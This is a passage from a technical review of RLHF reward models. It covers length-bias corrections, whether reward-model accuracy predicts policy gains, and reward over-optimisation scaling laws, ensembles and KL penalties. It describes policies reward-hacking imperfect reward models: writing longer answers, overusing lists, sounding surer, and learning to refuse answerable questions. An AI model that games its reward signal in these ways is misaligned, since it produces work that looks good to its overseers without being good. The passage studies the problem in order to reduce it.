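| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM | Local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM | Neuron intervention | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | Neuron intervention | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

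Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard, as they stress, but mainly because it changes little. It raised Hard accuracy by 1.9 points for GRM and lowered it by 0.8 for FsfairX. The plain length penalty had a better average over the three groups than their method for both models. Local regression reversed the bias in FsfairX, which then did far better on Hard than on Easy.

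The intervention looks better when the reward models label data for training a policy. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers with its own, the intervention raised the win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. When the win rates were adjusted for length, the penalty did better, with 44.5% against 41.9% for the intervention. Which correction is better therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is justified.

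### Biases that move elsewhere

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning, using the Skywork Llama reward model and a length penalty. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. This reward model penalises hedging heavily, so a policy that can't gain reward by writing more may gain it by sounding surer.

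Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a benchmark of fixed responses can separate a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects it, even if the true reward of every response is known. The optimised policy writes different responses from those in the benchmark, and the corrected reward model may behave differently on them. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out a shifted or overcorrected bias. They recommend testing a correction on at least two policies, through best-of-N sampling or training, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness.

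## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

A more accurate reward model usually gives better results in best-of-N sampling. The link is much weaker in reinforcement learning, where a higher benchmark score often doesn't improve the policy once the reward model is reasonably good. In one set of experiments, the reward models with the highest scores were among the worst choices.

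### Choosing among 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, which cover maths, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven benchmarks.

A strong correlation makes sense, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, which is mostly what the benchmark measures. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality best predicted task performance, and Math predicted the maths and coding results especially well. Focus and Ties predicted less, probably because none of the seven tasks tests those skills directly.

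The result also depends on having a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice among them to matter much. If 15 of the 16 are correct, a random pick is correct 94% of the time. The correlation covers reward models with a wide range of scores, so it is little help in judging whether a two-point difference between good reward models matters.

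### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO on prompts from the Tulu 3 preference mix. They averaged scores over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data, scores 60.3.

| Backbone and preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
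| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu mix or both mixes | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu mix or both mixes | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork mix only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point spread on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference after PPO. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The worst reward model, however, lowered the policy from 54.1 to 38.0. The benchmark can therefore identify reward models to avoid, but it didn't help choose among the usable ones.

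The Llama reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, yet they raised the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of the models trained on flipped labels did as well as the best of them. Across the 14 models not trained on flipped labels, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.66 with best-of-16 performance and −0.72 with performance after PPO. The negative correlation comes mostly from the gap between the rows, so it doesn't show that more accurate reward models generally give worse policies.

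Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in RL. The most direct evidence on lineage comes from reward models trained on the Tulu mix for one epoch at the same learning rate. The one with the Llama backbone produced a policy that scored 56.4. Two with the Tulu SFT backbone produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, although these two reward models scored about ten points lower on the benchmark.

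### Other explanations for the drop

The average gap of 4.5 points between the matched and Llama groups is probably too large to be chance, since two Llama reward models with the same data and settings gave policies 1.3 points apart. It is less clear that lineage is the cause.

All 17 runs used the same starting policy, so the results can't show whether Llama reward models did worse because they were mismatched with that policy or because they are simply worse for PPO. A test would be to train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model and see whether the Llama ones then gave better results. The need for a shared tokenizer also ruled out Qwen and Gemma backbones, so Malik and colleagues tested only a mild mismatch, between two descendants of Llama 3.1 8B.

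The PPO settings may have suited the Tulu reward models better. If the Llama reward models' scores were too close together, the KL penalty would keep the policy too near its starting point, and a smaller penalty should help. Malik and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. If the scores were too far apart, a larger penalty would help, but they don't report trying one. However, they kept the best checkpoint from each run, and an early checkpoint would not have moved far from the starting policy, so this explanation is less likely too.

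The drop might also come from the network PPO uses to predict reward. Developers often initialise this network from the reward model, as OpenAI did in 2022. If the Tulu runs did the same, changing the reward model's backbone also changed the predictor's, which may have made its predictions worse.

The Llama models could judge Tulu's writing, because they did best on the best-of-16 test, where Tulu 3 8B SFT also wrote the responses. Any problem with their judgement must therefore appear later in training, or lie in the size of the score gaps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. A reward model from the policy's own lineage might stay more accurate under that shift, but the PPO runs don't test this.

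The evidence on prompts is even weaker, because the Skywork mix differs from the Tulu mix in size, labels and responses as well as prompts (the Tulu mix includes some of Tulu's own responses). The reward models trained on Skywork data alone were also worse at picking Tulu's best responses, so some of the drop might be due to ordinary inaccuracy. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu mix did no harm, which suggests that the problem comes from leaving out relevant data rather than from including other data.

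### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a more accurate reward model can be less useful for training a policy. Suppose there are only three possible responses to a prompt. The table shows each response's true quality, how often each of two policies gives it, and its score from each of two reward models.

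| Response | True quality | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Flat scores | Steep scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.0 | 30% | 49.9% | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The flat model ranks all three correctly. The steep model wrongly puts C above B. In the simplest version of policy-gradient training, each response has its own logit, the number that determines its probability. Without a KL penalty, the logit changes at the rate

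probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

For Policy 1, the flat model's average score is 0.498, so the logit of A rises at a rate of 0.2 × (0.52 − 0.498) = 0.0044. The steep model's average score is 0.266, so the rate is 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.266) = 0.127, which is 29 times as fast. True quality initially rises about 14 times as fast with the steep model, despite its mistake.

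For Policy 2, the steep model is the worse choice. The policy almost never produces A, so the large score for A hardly affects training. The model's small, wrong preference for C over B mainly drives the updates instead, and average quality falls. Training with the flat model improves this policy, though slowly.

A developer could fix this one prompt by multiplying the flat scores by 30. But a reward model normally has one scale for all prompts, and a Bradley-Terry model can give each prompt a different offset. Razin and colleagues normalise each reward model so that its scores have a variance of 1 across prompts and responses. They define reward variance as the variance in scores among a policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If the reward variance is 0.3, about 30% of the total variance is between responses to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts.

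Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. This holds however accurate the reward model is, and whether reward is measured by the model's own scores or by true quality. Training is slow because a low variance makes the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly as the policy changes.

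They also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The fast one gives a high score to a single good response and low scores to everything else. A further theorem shows that the faster of two reward models can become the slower one when the starting policy changes, as in the example. These theorems prove that such cases exist, but not how often real reward models behave this way, and they assume exact gradients and very small training steps. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

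The training algorithm matters too. GRPO, in its usual form, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, which should help when a reward model's scores vary little. *GOPO* (2026) trains on ranks instead of scores and reports better results than GRPO on an instruction-following benchmark. But rescaling also enlarges noise, so a reward model that can't tell two responses apart would still push the policy towards one of them.

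### Reward variance in practice

Testing the theory requires a known true reward, so Razin and colleagues used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They relabelled UltraFeedback with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the policy, a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

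| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

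After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were only six reward models, though, and the negative correlations are partly due to one that Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. In three variations with a 1B policy, the correlation fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 for variance alone and ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 for the average.

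In the table, a reward model trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate of the trained models on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Including some of the policy's responses in the preference data is therefore likely to help, whichever backbone the developer chooses.

### Crossing policies with reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with each of four public reward models. These runs can test the lineage claim in a way that the Tulu runs can't. The two Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs) come from the same developer but have different backbones. The table shows the gain in ArmoRM's reward, averaged over three runs. Each reward model's heading includes its RewardBench score.

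| Policy | GRM, Gemma 2 2B (88.4) | GRM, Llama 3.2 3B (90.9) | Tulu 2, Llama 3 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B SFT | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
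| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

No reward model is best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all six policies, but it was the least accurate on their responses and never gave the largest gain. High variance helps only if the reward model usually scores the better response higher.

Lineage seems to matter less here than it did in the PPO runs. On the four Llama policies, the Llama GRM's average gain is 0.193 and the Gemma GRM's is 0.182, a lead of about 6% for the Llama GRM. Some of that lead could arise because ArmoRM is also built on Llama 3 8B. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO on three of the policies, the two GRMs had the same average gain on the two Llama policies. On this evidence, a mismatched backbone reduces the gain slightly or not at all.

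Differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results. Razin and colleagues used RLOO and GRPO, which don't need PPO's value network, so a fault in that network would affect only the PPO runs. They also measured reward on the training prompts after two epochs, while Malik and colleagues measured performance on separate tasks, and a policy could gain reward without getting better at maths.

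### Later tests

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the cross-policy experiment, with 13 reward models and four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 for every policy, and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the exact values mean little. But a correlation as strong as the 0.87 for best-of-N would probably have shown up.

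They argue that accuracy predicts so little about the resulting policy because it counts every mistake equally. If two responses both score below the policy's average, both will usually lose probability, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. Some mistakes even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. With accurate scores, the mediocre response's logit initially rises 26 times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response. A reward model that wrongly gives that response a low score avoids this problem.

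Shang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the result of RL better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4. The measure requires samples from the policy, so a leaderboard cannot publish one score that applies to every policy.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7B policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, after controlling for style. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy. The policy tended to gain reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7B reward model, but answer lengths were much more stable with the 72B model. This suggests that increasing a reward model's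 size can make it harder to exploit in ways that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure.

A mismatched reward model has also worked well in at least one case. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Skywork's older Llama 3.1 8B reward model to train a Gemma 2 policy and a Qwen3 policy. With a new RL algorithm, the Qwen3 policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The experiment did not include a matched reward model for comparison, so a Qwen reward model might have done even better.

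### Copying the recipe

For RL, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model on a backbone from the policy's own lineage, using the preference data and training method of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that model. For best-of-N, they consider a leaderboard a reasonable guide to choosing a finished model.

The advice is sensible even though the lineage effect behind it is uncertain, because training the reward model has benefits that don't depend on lineage. The developer can add responses from the policy, use suitable prompts and avoid problems with tokenizers and chat templates. This requires another training run and another search for a learning rate, which take little compute compared with large-scale RL. The advice is harder to follow if the recipe's data isn't public.

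A possible drawback of using a reward model from the policy's lineage is that the two may share errors. If both descend from a model that learned a false claim, the policy will repeat the claim and the reward model won't penalize it. A shared bias towards a style is less of a concern, because it raises the scores of all the policy's responses by similar amounts and largely cancels out when training compares them. A shared factual error still affects the comparison, because the reward model scores the wrong answer above the right one.

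A judge from a different model family than the policy can still accept many of the policy's errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested three generative judges on incorrect programs written by Qwen3 1.7B. Qwen3 1.7B itself accepted 44.5% of them, Qwen3 8B accepted 25.7%, and Gemma 3 12B, the only judge from another family, accepted 60.0%. All three accepted the same program 16.4% of the time, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge didn't solve the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also warns that a different architecture or provider does not guarantee independent failures.

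A judge's consistent errors can also affect the policy. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge underrates a whole category of correct answers, the trained policy can learn to refuse questions it could otherwise answer. Using several judges doesn't help if they all underrate the same category.

These results come from generative judges, and none compares how many errors a scalar reward model shares with policies from its own lineage and with policies from other lineages. Some evidence suggests that a policy can still improve when its judge has the same backbone. In *R-Align* (2026), Qwen3 8B improved on average after RL with an untrained copy of itself as the judge, mainly on general chat tasks. But the average can rise even if particular factual errors remain.

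A developer can check most of this before a full run. Razin and colleagues needed only 500 prompts with ten responses each to measure reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own output. People, programs or a model from another family can label a sample of the policy's responses, with extra attention to those that both the policy and the reward model favour. Two short RL runs, one with the best matched reward model and one with the best public one, would then test the lineage effect on the policy the developer plans to train.

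## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

Searching for high-scoring responses finds good ones, but also ones that the reward model overrates. The harder the search, the more the choice of response depends on the reward model's mistakes. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Larger backbones, more preference pairs, ensembles and retraining all delay this fall, but they are much less effective against mistakes that all the reward models share.

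### Choosing the best of N noisy scores

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If the policy produces 16 responses, the highest score will average 2.50, but the true quality of that response will average only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error, because a response is more likely to score highest if the reward model overestimates its quality.

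Errors of this kind waste effort but don't make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that expected true quality is then a fixed share of the score:

share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

The share here is one half, so drawing more responses always helps, though only half as much as the scores suggest.

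Quality can fall if a few of the reward model's errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose the model badly misjudges something in one response in 100, scoring that response 10 when its true quality is −2. Such a response will get the highest score almost every time it appears.

| Responses drawn | Winner's score, ordinary errors only | Winner's true quality, ordinary errors only | Chance of drawing a misjudged response | Winner's true quality with misjudged responses |
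|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | −0.62 |

True quality now peaks at about a dozen responses. With 100, the winner is worse than a response picked at random.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which a small reward model chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers it chose "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. From 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model, which stood in for true quality, scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many questions. From 30,000 answers to the same riddle, the small model chose one about potholes that the large model scored 0.55.

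### A large reward model as the teacher

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human labels would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter OpenAI reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking whichever response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and all the backbones were GPT-3 models. The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

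The experiment is a case of teacher-labelled reward modelling in which the teacher is never wrong, because its scores define the truth. The measured decline therefore comes entirely from the gap between proxy and teacher. A real teacher's mistakes would add to the decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a further source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

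### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. They set the average gold score of the starting policy to zero and fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The coefficient *a* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so their values differ between the two curves.

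The best-of-N curve is *ad* − *bd*², and its slope is *a* − 2*bd*. The gold score therefore peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it reaches *a*²/(4*b*). (A caption in the paper gives *a*/(2*b*) as the maximum score, but that is the value of *d* at the peak.) For RL, the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where it equals *bd*.

For best-of-N, a formula gives the divergence without any measurement:

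KL = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

With 16 responses, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, so its square root, *d*, is 1.35. If the gold score is *d*(*a* − *bd*), with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses. Sixteen responses already reach 0.99, or 79% of the peak. If *b* were 0.4, the peak would come at about 12 responses, and 16 would be slightly too many. A test with 16 responses can therefore miss over-optimisation entirely if the reward model is fairly robust.

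Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. The RL formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy.

RL also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Gao and colleagues found the methods much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although RL reached a higher peak gold score.

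The problem also occurs in methods that do without a reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to results from these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the RL curve. The results therefore support the finding that performance rises and then falls more strongly than they support either formula.

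The curves are still the standard account. For particular reward models and policies, they show Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, claims that they prove the law, but the bell-curve example shows that an imperfect measure can remain a useful target indefinitely.

### Larger backbones and more pairs

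With the policy and the data fixed, Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew. In RL, *a* was almost the same for every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller *b*. For example, with *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the peak gold score in RL from 3.1 at *d* = 10 to 5.0 at *d* = 20. Later work, including Nvidia's comparison of 7B and 72B reward models, supports the finding on size.

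The gold scores of a 1.2B policy and a 6B policy peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise faster. The 6B policy gained less because it started out better.

More preference pairs also helped, but Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect with a simple formula. Reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs. Four passes over 2,000 pairs did no better than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 different pairs did much better.

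In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula for the effect of data, using more recent models. Their gold model is a 70B reward model from Nvidia, and the proxies' backbones are Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 pairs and tested each on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they chose the *N* that gave the highest gold score.

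That peak rose very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of pairs. Increasing *M* from 1,000 to 10,000 raises √(ln *M*) by 0.41, and increasing it to 100,000 adds only another 0.36. The trend persisted when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for an exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks and ln *M* explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, ln *M* fitted that proxy slightly better. √(ln *M*) fitted the larger proxies better, and growth proportional to *M* or √*M* fitted far worse in every case.

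Their theory explains why both divergence and data limit the gain. Each sets an upper limit, and the smaller one applies. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy with divergence *K* can improve on the starting policy by more than σ√(2*K*). For best-of-16 this limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect reward model would achieve 1.77σ. By a similar argument, the gain from *M* pairs is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)), where *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

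A developer should therefore let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. In best-of-N the divergence is about ln *N* − 1, so *N* can grow at most in proportion to the dataset. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and an idealised form of RL that reweights existing responses. They didn't use human labels or train a policy, so the formula remains untested for actual RL.

### Ensembles

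If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one scores too highly may not get an inflated score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same pairs, varying only the random seed, which sets the reward head's starting weights and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies each method to two made-up responses.

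| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Overrated by one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The mean still prefers the overrated response, while the cautious combinations reject it.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7B gold model, proxies of up to 1.3B and a 1.4B policy. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With 44M proxies and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In best-of-N, the cautious combinations did not over-optimise, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious combinations also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

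Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined where the differences between ensemble members come from and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Humans labelled the preference pairs for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts.

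The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most about one percentage point. But when two 3B reward models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained backbone and 40% if they didn't. Pretraining therefore affects which mistakes a reward model makes, even when the architecture, the recipe and the preference pairs are identical.

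This made ensembles with different pretraining seeds more useful. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the starting policy. The other reward models all have 3B parameters, and each ensemble uses the mean of five scores.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
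| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble again did better than single models. The advantage of different pretraining seeds was significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

The differences were larger in RL. The next table shows the judge's average score for dialogue policies trained with PPO at several KL penalty weights.

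| KL penalty weight | Single 220M model | Five 220M models, different fine-tuning seeds | Five 220M models, different pretraining seeds | Single 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 |

The choice of reward model hardly matters when the penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the single small model fails first, then the ensembles. The single 3B model outperforms an ensemble of five 220M models at every setting, so a developer who can use a larger backbone should probably try one before an ensemble of small models.

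Ensembles kept the mistakes that all their members made. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after RL against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chances of making an error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but far from that boundary they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, leaving no disagreement for the ensemble to penalise.

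This is a serious limit for teacher-labelled data, since every ensemble member learns from the same teacher. If the teacher consistently prefers longer answers, changing the seeds or the backbone won't make the members disagree about length. Coste and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem, because they used the same model to label the preferences and to evaluate the results.

Few developers can pretrain five backbones, but they could combine existing ones from different families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. These families differ in the values and tastes their outputs express, which suggests that combining them would add diversity, though neither ensemble study tested this. The members' scores would also need a common scale and zero point. Even with a single family, Eisenstein and colleagues centred the scores so that a median or minimum would be meaningful.

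Ensembles that use less compute tend to be less diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier methods that put several reward heads on one backbone, train several LoRA corrections, or average the weights of several reward models into one. In the work it cites, LoRA ensembles were harder to exploit than separate heads. Separate heads all use the same hidden state, so an error in it can affect every score.

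### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, regardless of the reward. In the PPO table, raising the weight from 0.025 to 0.1 prevents the single 220M model from failing. But the penalty restricts improvements as well as exploits. At a weight of 0.3, the 3B model scores only a third as high as it does at 0.025.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than early stopping would. At a given divergence, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score. The penalised policies had higher proxy scores, so the gap between their proxy and gold scores was wider. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

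A penalty works better combined with other remedies than on its own. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation of a single reward model, and this noticeably reduced the final gold score. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the score.

Early stopping doesn't require choosing a weight, but the developer has to know when true quality has peaked, which the reward doesn't show. A second reward model trained on the same pairs is a poor check. Eisenstein and colleagues found a larger decline when PaLM 2 judged the policies than when a reward model trained on the same preference data did. A developer could instead have the teacher compare responses from each checkpoint with those of the starting policy, which would reveal where the reward model has departed from the teacher. Finding the teacher's own errors requires human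 judges or tasks with known answers.

### Bounded rewards

A policy has less to gain from extreme scores if the reward has a ceiling. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the score through a sigmoid after subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

reward = σ(score − reference score)

The method averages this over several reference responses to make the reward more stable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the probability that the policy's response would beat a reference.

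Suppose the reference response scores 1. A response that scores 2 gets a bounded reward of 0.731, one that scores 5 gets 0.982, and one that scores 9 gets 0.9997. Going from 5 to 9 adds 4 to the raw reward but less than 0.02 to the bounded one. Subtracting the reference score also removes each prompt's arbitrary offset.

But the sigmoid doesn't change the order of the scores, so a response that the reward model overrates still gets a higher reward than an honest one, and best-of-N picks the same responses as before. The sigmoid also shrinks the reward differences among responses well above the reference, so the policy learns more slowly from real improvements there.

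### Retraining on the policy's new responses

As the policy changes, its responses become less like those in the preference data. The most direct remedy is to collect new pairs from the current policy, label them and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then

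gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d* + *b* ln *k*)

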